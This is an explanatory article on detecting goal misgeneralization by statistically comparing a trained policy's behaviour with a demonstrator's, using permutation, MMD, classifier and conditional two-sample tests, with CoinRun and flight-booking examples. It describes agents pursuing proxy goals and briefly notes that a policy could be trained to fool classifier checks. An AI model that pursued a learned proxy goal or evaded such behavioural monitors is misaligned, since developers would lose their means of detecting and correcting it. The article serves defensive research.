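# Detecting divergent generalization by statistically comparing learned behavior with demonstrated behavior

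## What is compared, and what is a wrongly learned goal?

In imitation learning, a person or another system performs a task, and a machine-learning algorithm adjusts a new system until it responds to the recorded situations in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Either way, developers see the finished system behave well in the situations they trained it on and have to guess how it will behave in others. One way they can be wrong is goal misgeneralization, where the system stays as skilled as before in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Developers might detect this before it causes harm by comparing what the system does with what a trusted performer of the task does, using existing statistical tests for whether two sets of data came from the same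 source.

A policy is a trained system, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each response given an input. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behavior the policy should match. A demonstration is a recorded input or sequence of inputs, with the demonstrator's response.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it two of her past choices. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that reproduce Alice's choices. Her own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. From the first list, she chose a nonstop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. From the second, she chose a nonstop night flight at 8 over a one-stop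 night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. The weights +1, −5 and +2 also reproduce both choices, because the penalty on stops is large enough to rank the nonstop flight first in each list. But with these weights the assistant prefers expensive flights and night flights, so given a cheap nonstop day flight and an expensive nonstop night flight, it books the expensive one.

The assistant has learned a proxy goal, meaning a goal that calls for the same behavior as the intended one in training but not everywhere. The new pair of flights is a distinguishing input, meaning one on which the two goals call for different behavior.

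### The CoinRun experiment

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated 100,000 training levels, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a few routes, but in every one the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent (the usual word for a policy that acts step by step in an environment) became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin at random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

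The agent did pick up some coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. This suggests that the agent had been running into coins that happened to be in its path.

"Run right" is only one reading of what the agent learned. "Run to the wall" fits the same behavior, since the wall is also at the right. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Catching a wrong goal by comparing behavior works the same way, by finding an input on which two candidate goals would lead to different behavior and observing what the agent does.

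The CoinRun agent learned from reward alone, without demonstrations, so treating the game as a case of demonstrated behavior means imagining a competent player who goes for the coin wherever it is. In the training levels, that player and the agent would end up in the same place. An actual comparison would need a real player, perhaps a person or an agent trained with randomly placed coins.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

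Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to maximize in a changed environment its behavioral objective. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something else. If the agent stops doing anything sensible, they call this a capability generalization failure.

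Shah and colleagues set three criteria for their examples. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, without any further training in between. It must visibly keep clear capabilities in the new setting. And an observer must be able to attribute some goal to it, which means pointing to a nontrivial task on which its behavior scores close to the best possible. The CoinRun agent qualifies because it misses the coin but still jumps and dodges, and is very good at getting to the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do that task well. Langosco and colleagues do not require this. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal or to have a desire.

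In one of their environments, the same agent fails in both ways. The agent earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, and in training a partner bot often shows it that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent capably followed it through many obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

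The distinction between incompetence and a wrongly learned goal also affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans using two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but if the scoring is systematically off, they can make matters worse because the policy then plans more effectively toward the wrong outcome.

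Saying that a network has learned a goal adds little if the network behaves erratically outside its training situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, across 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. One score per object, fitted to part of the data, correctly predicted the favored object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Agents trained in two stages were still partly drawn to features of the first target after the second stage rewarded a different one. Behavior outside training was orderly, at least in these toy mazes, which is encouraging for a statistical test because it needs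 differences that recur.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some goal misgeneralization may well occur and escape detection, but objects that no known example comes close to the degree that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many examples rely on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This refers to another game from Langosco and colleagues, in which only opening chests earned reward and the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could not use. The objection about severity is fair. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to display the effect, so those examples provide little information about how common it is. The argument about language models is weaker, since a model may be able to describe the intended goal and still act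 on another. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization even requires that the model be capable of the intended task.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a failure in the instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the coin agent as its illustration, reserves the term "goal misspecification" for cases where developers or users supply an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The CoinRun reward was correct wherever the coin was placed. Comparing an agent with a demonstrator cannot catch misspecification in the demonstrator's own behavior, because an agent that perfectly copies the wrong behavior will pass.

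### Responses and inputs

Here x is an input and y is a response. The demonstrator's response distribution is p(y|x), the probability that the demonstrator gives response y to input x. The policy's response distribution is q(y|x). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, instead uses q for the expert and p for the learner. What counts as an input is partly a matter of choice. In CoinRun, x could be a single frame of the game and y a single button press, or x could be the layout of a level and y the whole path through it.

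Inputs also have distributions. Let d(x) be the demonstrated input distribution, which produced the inputs in the demonstrations, and let t(x) be the test input distribution, from which the tester draws inputs for the comparison. In CoinRun, d(x) covers only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, while t(x) may include levels with the coin anywhere. Keeping inputs and responses separate helps us avoid mistaking a difference in inputs for a difference in behavior. For example, two players with identical habits leave different records if one of them met harder levels.

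On inputs from d(x), a policy with a proxy goal may match the demonstrator exactly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalize this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both goals make the same policies optimal under every training distribution. Suppose a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the second goal leads to very poor results by the intended standard somewhere outside training. They prove that the method may then return an agent that pursues the second goal there. The lemma does not give a probability for this outcome. In practice, networks and algorithms favor some goals over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn because they rely on simpler features or yield reward more often.

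In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) classify individual game levels by the same idea. A level is distinguishing if some policy is optimal there for the proxy goal but not for the intended goal. All other levels are non-distinguishing. They worry most about the case where almost no training levels are distinguishing but almost all levels after deployment are. Demonstrations held out from training offer little protection in that case if they also come from d(x).

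### A small test, worked through

Suppose a coin-seeking player and the trained agent each play ten new levels, drawn at random from the same generator, with the coin somewhere in the middle. An observer records only whether they take the coin. The player takes it in nine levels and the agent in three.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test may reject. Here, it is that player and agent take the coin with the same probability. If that is true, the labels "player" and "agent" are unrelated to success, and the twelve successes could have fallen anywhere among the twenty games. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty games into two groups of ten, and in 3,652 of them the groups differ by at least six coins, as the observed groups did. The ratio, about 0.02, is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other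 assumption behind the calculation hold.

The tester picks a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger. The cut-off limits the false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given difference is present, and it depends heavily on the size of that difference. If the player takes the coin 90 percent of the time and the agent 30 percent, ten games each give a power of about 67 percent, so the test would miss this large divergence about a third of the time. If the agent takes the coin 70 percent of the time, power falls to about 6 percent. With a hundred games each, power for this smaller difference rises above 90 percent.

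More data therefore helps. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (2014) defines a consistent test as one whose power approaches 1 as the samples grow whenever the null hypothesis is false. But that guarantee covers only differences that exist on the inputs being compared. A million games with the coin at the right-hand end would not reveal whether an agent runs for the coin or just runs right.

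Test results are also easy to misread. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common errors, several of which matter here. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 2 percent chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A large p-value does not establish that policy and demonstrator behave alike, since there may be too little data to detect a difference. In a very large sample, a difference too small to matter in practice can produce a tiny p-value. A small p-value may also reflect a violated assumption, for instance because somebody ran many comparisons and reported the most striking one.

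A false-alarm rate of 5 percent means that the test flags 5 percent of the policies that learned the right goal, but the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. If a developer tests 1,000 policies, ten of which have learned a wrong goal, and the test has a power of two thirds, it raises about seven correct alarms and about fifty false ones. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found confusions of this general kind widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

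### The proposal

The proposal is to choose a test input distribution, collect responses to inputs sampled from it, and test the null hypothesis that p(y|x) = q(y|x) on those inputs. Developers would treat a rejection as an early warning that the policy may have learned a different goal, and would investigate before relying on the policy.

The closest published procedure, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), checks whether a commercial interface to a language model serves the model it should. An auditor fixes a distribution over prompts, samples completions from the interface and from a reference copy of the model, and tests whether the two distributions of completions are equal. Equality is a reasonable expectation there, but a policy will usually differ from its demonstrator in some harmless way, and a developer needs to find the differences that matter.

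For the warning to be useful, the test has to be valid, meaning that its actual false-alarm rate matches the one the tester chose. It also needs enough data for decent power, which is harder to achieve when comparing paths through a game or pages of text, because they can vary in far more ways than a yes-or-no answer about a coin. The test inputs have to include distinguishing inputs, on which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior, even though the tester may not know which proxy goal to look for.

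Someone also has to know the correct behavior on those inputs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. Sometimes the designers' intention is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This is an error only if the designers cared about shape rather than color, and the training did not specify which.

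A well-founded rejection still needs interpreting, because q(y|x) can differ from p(y|x) when the player jumps a moment earlier than the agent, when the agent gets stuck on a crate, or when the agent runs past the coin. The agent has learned a different goal only in the last case.

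## How does a two-sample test work on recorded behavior?

A two-sample test checks whether two samples came from the same distribution. In the coin comparison, each outcome was a yes or a no, so the gap between the groups was easy to measure. Recorded behavior is usually more complicated, for instance a sequence of game frames with the button pressed at each one. The tester then needs a test statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the two samples become less alike, and a way to find out how large that number gets by chance.

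### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can be used with any statistic to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value at least as large as the one observed. The tester pools the demonstrator's and policy's records and computes the statistic with the true labels, which show who produced each record. The tester then shuffles the labels, keeping each group's size unchanged, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the true one, whose statistic is at least as large as the one from the true labels.

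If policy and demonstrator behave alike, every labeling was equally likely, as in the coin example, so the true labeling's statistic has at most a 5 percent chance of ranking in the top 5 percent. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) sets out this argument, which holds at any sample size but requires exchangeable records, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable under the null hypothesis. The tester must also fix the statistic before seeing the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in its account of permutation tests.

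With a hundred records from each source there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ labelings, too many to check, so testers use a random sample of them. If B out of w random shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the one from the true labeling, the p-value is (B + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) justifies this formula. With 999 shuffles and B = 19, the p-value is 0.02. Adding 1 to B and to w counts the true labeling. Without this, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle gave a statistic at least as large. If each source has only three records, there are just 20 labelings, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however different the records are.

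Exchangeability is easy to violate with recorded behavior, because frames from the same game resemble each other. Suppose two players with identical habits each play a different level, and a tester shuffles their 2,000 frames individually. The shuffles mix frames from the two levels, while the true labels keep them separate. The true labeling therefore looks very unusual, and the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the players behave the same way. The tester should shuffle whole games instead, which requires many games.

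### Maximum mean discrepancy

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes a statistic that works for complicated records, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Any function that assigns a number to each record has an average over the demonstrator's records and an average over the policy's. If the two distributions are the same, these averages agree for every such function, apart from sampling noise. The MMD is the largest gap between the two averages over a chosen family of functions.

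Searching through the functions is unnecessary if the family comes from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two records are. Let u and u′ be independent records from the demonstrator, and v and v′ independent records from the policy. Then, writing E for an average,

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

This is the average similarity within the demonstrator's records, plus the average similarity within the policy's, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

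Suppose each record is a single move, left or right, and the kernel is 1 if two moves are equal and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator moves right 90 percent of the time and the policy 70 percent. Two demonstrator moves match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two policy moves with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A demonstrator move and a policy move match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. The squared MMD would be 0 if both moved right equally often.

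The tester estimates the three averages from pairs of recorded moves, without comparing any move with itself. Ten moves from each source in exactly these proportions give an estimate of 0.013. About 58 percent of all labelings give an estimate at least that large, so this is no evidence of a difference. With a hundred moves from each source, the estimate is 0.074, and fewer than one labeling in a thousand gives an estimate that large.

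Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any pair of distributions. These thresholds are conservative because they have to cover the worst case. For the hundred moves, one of them is an MMD of about 0.49, while the corresponding estimate is only 0.28, so the test would miss a difference that shuffling detects easily.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. They prefer characteristic kernels, for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score falls smoothly as the distance between two records grows, is characteristic.

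Even so, a kernel can be useless with the amount of data available. The equal-or-not kernel would almost always return 0 for complete paths through a game, because two paths are almost never identical. If no two recorded paths match, the estimated MMD is 0 under every labeling, and the test never rejects. A useful kernel for paths has to return a value above 0 for paths that are partly similar, so someone has to decide what counts as similar. The test's power also tends to fall as records gain dimensions.

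No test statistic can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that is easy to adapt to games. A system could store 10,000 of the demonstrator's games and replay one at random each time. In a sample of 100 games from this system, there is about a 61 percent chance that no game appears twice, in which case the sample is statistically identical to 100 fresh games by the demonstrator. Any test would struggle to detect the difference, even though the system cannot play a new level.

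### Training a classifier

The tester can let a machine-learning algorithm look for the difference instead of choosing a kernel by hand. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester takes equal numbers of records from the demonstrator and the policy, labels the demonstrator's 0 and the policy's 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training part and a held-out part. A classifier, such as a small neural network, learns from the training part to predict the label. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the held-out part, which the tester compares with the accuracy expected from guessing.

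If both sources behave alike, each held-out guess is correct with probability 1/2. The accuracy over n held-out cases has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is about 0.035 for 200 cases. If the classifier gets 60 percent of the 200 right, its accuracy is 0.10 above chance, or z = 0.10/0.035 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations. Guessing would do this well about 0.3 percent of the time.

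Even the best possible classifier would be only 60 percent accurate in the left-right example. It would guess "demonstrator" for every move to the right and "policy" for every move to the left, which is correct for 90 percent of the demonstrator's moves and 30 percent of the policy's, an average of 60. The tester therefore uses the accuracy to judge how different the two sources look and the p-value to judge how sure to be that they differ at all.

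Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60 percent and the cut-off is 0.05, the power is about 89 percent with 200 held-out cases and about 41 percent with 50. But holding out more records for testing leaves fewer for training, and a flexible classifier that could find subtle patterns needs more training data than a simple one.

In their experiments, a small neural network distinguished machine-learning papers on different topics with a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of topics, using between 138 and 394 held-out cases. The power of the best version of the MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 on the same pairs. Papers on different topics are much easier to tell apart than two players with slightly different habits, so these figures do not carry over to policies. A classifier may fail to beat chance because the sources are alike,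 because the classifier is too weak, or because training taught the policy to fool classifiers.

To see where the two distributions differ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the records that the classifier labels most confidently. The MMD's witness function, the function whose average differs most between the two samples, can be used in a similar way. In the left-right example, it is positive for moves to the right and negative for moves to the left.

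### Comparing inputs and responses together

So far, each record has been a single move, without the situation in which the player made it. A real record contains an input x and a response y, and a tester could feed both to the kernel or the classifier. The demonstrator produces a record with probability d(x)p(y|x). When the policy acts on its own, it meets inputs from a distribution r(x), which may differ from d(x), and produces a record with probability r(x)q(y|x). A joint test uses whole records to test whether these two products are equal.

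The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence shows what such a test mixes together. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over records drawn from P, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the divergence between the joint distributions splits into two parts, a result known as the chain rule:

KL(joint) = KL(d ‖ r) + average over x from d of KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)).

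The input term, KL(d ‖ r), measures how much the two sources differ in the situations they encounter, and the response term measures how differently they act in the same situation.

Suppose a game has only two situations, open ground and a crate in the way. The demonstrator meets crates in 10 percent of frames and the policy in 50 percent, perhaps because the tester gave it harder levels, but they respond identically in each situation. The response term is 0 and the input term is 0.37. Now suppose the demonstrator and the policy meet crates equally often, but the demonstrator moves right 90 percent of the time in each situation and the policy 70 percent. The input term is 0 and the response term is 0.12. The best classifier would reach 70 percent accuracy in the first case, where the responses are identical, but only 60 percent in the second, where they differ.

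The response term averages only over the demonstrator's inputs, so it can be zero even for a policy with a proxy goal. Swapping the two distributions makes the response term average over the policy's inputs, where a proxy goal is more likely to show. But computing it then requires knowing how the demonstrator would respond to inputs the demonstrator may never have encountered.

If x is the layout of a level and y is the whole path through it, giving both sources the same levels makes the inputs match, so any difference in the records is a difference in responses. If x is a single frame, the inputs can still differ, because earlier button presses influence which frames come up later. A rejection still means that the policy and the demonstrator responded differently somewhere, since identical responses would lead to the same distribution of frames. But a small difference in responses may have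 had a large effect on the frames that followed.

### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this effect for behavioral cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, where a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's response to each recorded input. In a process called compounding error, a small mistake can take the policy to an input that the demonstrator never met. The policy wasn't trained on such inputs, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it even further from the demonstrations.

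Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's inputs. Ross and Bagnell proved that the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each may spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the first mistake ruins that step and every later one, about 4.9 steps are ruined on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T.

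They also propose a remedy, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, collects the demonstrator's correct response to each input the policy reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the demonstrator can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that researchers had for years been too pessimistic in reading the quadratic bound as a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. The paper analyzes training with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard for language models and penalizes the policy by −log q(y|x) for each recorded response. It tracks the probability that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a run, rather than an error rate per step. This probability is the same whether the policy or the demonstrator is in control, because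 both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Accuracy on the demonstrator's runs therefore carries over to the policy's own.

The older bound remains true. In the example with 100 steps, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is about 10 percent, and a disagreement can lose the reward from up to 100 steps, so the bound on the expected loss is again about 10. But Foster and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to make disagreement rare need not grow with the length of the task, T. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound on lost reward then grows in proportion to T if every step can earn a point, and does not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed cap. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make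 imitation worse.

The quadratic dependence remains for demonstrators who randomize and for policies with separate parameters at each step. The improvement also relies on the assumption that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained policies to imitate a demonstrator that used simulator information hidden from the policies. On tasks of 50 to 450 steps, behavioral cloning's relative shortfall grew strongly with task length. They suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, causes errors to compound. Human demonstrators also know and notice things that are missing from a policy's inputs.

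Robots that choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, can fare much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system dampens disturbances. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this.

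Compounding error can produce large differences that a joint test detects but that don't come from a wrong goal. One of Ross and colleagues' tasks was steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A policy for this task might turn slightly too little on bends and end up on the grass, where the demonstrator never drove. If half its frames showed grass, a classifier could identify those frames as the policy's without using the steering data. The test would reject decisively, even though the policy may have learned the right goal and steer almost perfectly on the road.

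That sensitivity has some value, because a small joint difference is a better guarantee of good performance than a small difference in responses on the demonstrator's inputs. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare behavioral cloning, which reduces the response term, with adversarial imitation, which trains the policy to make its whole records hard for a classifier to distinguish from the demonstrator's. In their worst-case bounds, the loss of reward grows with the square of the task's effective length for behavioral cloning and linearly for adversarial imitation.

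A large joint difference is much harder to interpret, because it can arise even if the two sources respond identically. According to Xu and colleagues, the best possible classifier assigns a probability of r(x)q(y|x) / (r(x)q(y|x) + d(x)p(y|x)) that a record came from the policy. In that case, the response probabilities q(y|x) and p(y|x) are equal and cancel, leaving r(x)/(r(x) + d(x)). In the crate example, the classifier would assign an 83 percent probability that any frame with a crate came from the policy, whichever button was pressed.

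The same thing can happen when the goal really is wrong. Suppose the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level and the agent runs past it to the wall. The later frames, which show the agent far to the right of an untouched coin, will look most suspicious because a coin-seeking player would rarely produce them. But the player has no recorded responses in those situations to compare with the agent's. The response that reveals the wrong goal came earlier, when the coin was within reach and the agent kept running.

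## Can responses be compared when the inputs differ?

Developers often have records of the demonstrator in one set of situations and of the policy in another, and want to know whether the two would respond alike in the same situation. The null hypothesis of a conditional two-sample test is that the demonstrator's response distribution, p(y|x), equals the policy's, q(y|x), for all inputs x except perhaps a set with zero probability. The demonstrator's input distribution, d(x), and the policy's, r(x), may differ.

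Shuffling the labels "policy" and "demonstrator" no longer works when the two meet different inputs. In the crate game, the demonstrator meets a crate in 10 percent of frames and the policy in 50 percent. Suppose both jump at 90 percent of crates and never on open ground, so the null hypothesis is true. In a hundred frames each, treated here as independent, the demonstrator jumps 9 times and the policy 45 times. Fewer than one labeling in a million gives a gap that large, so a permutation test on the number of jumps wrongly rejects the null hypothesis. This happens because the shuffles give each source about thirty crates, while the true labels give the demonstrator ten and the policy fifty. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) accordingly states its procedure of pooling and regrouping the records for sources that share an input distribution.

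With only two situations, the tester can shuffle the demonstrator and policy labels among the crate frames and, separately, among the open-ground frames. At crates, the demonstrator jumped 9 times out of 10 and the policy 45 times out of 50, which is the same rate. If the policy had jumped at only 20 of its 50 crates, shuffling within the crate frames would give a p-value of about 0.005. But real frames have thousands of pixels, and the demonstrator and policy may never encounter exactly the same frame, which would leave no group of identical inputs to shuffle within.

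### A limit on every test

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that this obstacle is fundamental. Their theorem covers inputs and responses that both vary continuously, any two sample sizes, and any test, including tests that use random numbers. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every pair of sources that respond alike, then its chance of detecting a difference is also at most α for every pair that respond differently. With α = 0.05, such a test detects even a gross divergence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. The result still holds when all values are restricted to a bounded range.

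A driving example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the input x is a car's distance to an obstacle, and at every distance the demonstrator brakes and the policy accelerates. In a second case, both brake if the ninth decimal of the distance is even and accelerate if it is odd. By coincidence, nearly all the demonstrator's distances have an even ninth decimal and nearly all the policy's have an odd one. The null hypothesis is true in this second case, but a test can't distinguish the records from those of the first case unless it examines the ninth decimal. For any given test, the rule can use a decimal far enough out that the test rejects the null hypothesis about equally often in both cases. A test that usually detected the real divergence would therefore usually raise a false alarm in the second case.

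Lee and colleagues derive their theorem from a 2020 result by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters on conditional independence. The response y and the source label z are conditionally independent given x if, once x is known, z gives no further information about y. In other words, the two sources respond alike to the same x. Shah and Peters assumed that each record's label is random, whereas a tester usually fixes the number of records from each source. To handle fixed numbers, Lee and colleagues imagine a much larger collection of randomly labeled records, from which the tester keeps only as many from each source as the two-sample test needs. If the collection is large enough, it almost always contains enough records from both sources. A powerful conditional two-sample test would therefore yield a powerful test of conditional independence, which Shah and Peters had ruled out.

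The theorem does not apply to discrete inputs that repeat, because the repeats would expose such a rule. If the only inputs are "crate" and "open ground", both sources respond to each input many times, and the tester can compare their responses directly. Screen images are technically discrete too, but there are so many possible images that exact repeats may be too rare to help.

For continuous inputs, the tester has to rule out some null distributions in advance. A natural assumption is that similar inputs lead to similar responses, which excludes the rule about the ninth decimal. This is plausible for many demonstrators but not guaranteed, since a player running toward a crate may switch abruptly to jumping at a certain distance. The available tests differ in what they assume and in what happens when their assumptions fail.

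### Predicting the source, and reweighting

The tester can use an existing test of conditional independence, such as the generalized covariance measure. That measure uses two models, one trained to predict the response from the input and the other to predict the source label from the input. The tester multiplies the two prediction errors for each record. If the sources respond alike, the products average zero. If the policy brakes less than is usual for the situation, its records tend to combine a positive label error with a negative braking error, so the average falls below zero. This test needs accurate predictions, and it can miss differences that leave the average response unchanged.

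Lee and colleagues give a method for converting any such test. It randomly chooses how many records to use from each source, slightly fewer than are available, so that the labels meet the independence test's assumptions. With 1,000 records from each source and the settings in their experiments, this discards about 5 percent of the data. They prove that, in large samples, the converted test keeps the original's false-alarm rate and power wherever the original test was reliable.

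Another approach is to make the policy's inputs resemble the demonstrator's by weighting each policy record by the density ratio d(x)/r(x). In the crate game, a crate frame gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and an open-ground frame gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The policy's 50 crate frames then count as 10, and its 45 jumps count as 9, the same as the demonstrator's. After reweighting, the tester can compute an MMD or train a classifier on whole records, and any remaining difference must come from the responses.

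In practice the tester has to estimate the ratio, usually with a classifier trained only on the inputs. If the samples are of equal size and the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from the demonstrator, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). The MMD version requires the average squared error of the estimated ratio to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Lee and colleagues use 80 percent of the evaluation data to estimate the ratio, which leaves only 20 percent for the test statistic.

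Reweighting can lose much of its power to detect a shift when the inputs differ a lot. In one of their simulations, the inputs had ten dimensions and came from two normal distributions with centers two standard deviations apart. One source's responses were shifted by 0.5, with heavy-tailed noise. At a sample size of 2,000 and a significance level of 0.05, the reweighted MMD test detected the shift in 9 percent of runs and had a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. When the researchers confined all inputs to a small box, which limits the density ratio, the same test detected the shift in every run. The generalized covariance measure, which does not use the ratio, detected it in 70 percent of runs without the box and 93 percent with it.

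A poor estimate of the ratio can also cause false alarms. Lee and colleagues resampled a superconductor dataset with 81 features so that the two groups had different inputs but identical responses. When a linear classifier estimated the ratio, several of the reweighting tests rejected too often. A more flexible classifier reduced the problem considerably.

### Ranking and smoothing

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) uses the density ratio to correct ranks. The tester estimates a score for each record, p(y|x)/q(y|x), which is high if the response is more typical of the demonstrator than of the policy. The tester then puts one policy record in a batch with several demonstrator records, often ten, and computes the weighted share of the batch that scores lower than the policy record, breaking ties at random. The weights correct for the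 difference in inputs. If policy and demonstrator respond alike, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If they respond differently, it tends to fall below 1/2, because the policy's responses tend to get low scores.

For K separate batches with an average share of Ū, the test statistic is √(12K) × (1/2 − Ū), and the test rejects at the 0.05 level if the statistic exceeds 1.645. For example, 100 batches with an average share of 0.45 give 1.73, just enough to reject.

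A bad estimate of the ratio used as the score reduces the test's power but does not raise the false-alarm rate, because under the null hypothesis the ranks are uniform for any score. Errors in the ratio used for the weights do raise it. When Hu and Lei estimated the weights with random forests, classifiers that average many decision trees, the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in every model they simulated. Chen and Lei (2025), in *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics with Application to Conditional Distribution Testing*, adjust such a test to reduce the effect of estimation errors. They too find that only some of the estimates can be inaccurate without making the test invalid.

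Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, compare responses at nearby inputs without using the density ratio. For an input x, their measure, the conditional energy distance, is twice the average distance between a demonstrator response and a policy response, minus both the average distance between two demonstrator responses and the average distance between two policy responses. It is zero only if the demonstrator and the policy have the same distribution of responses to x. Because the records rarely contain two responses to the same x, the test averages over records with similar inputs and gives the closest ones the most weight.

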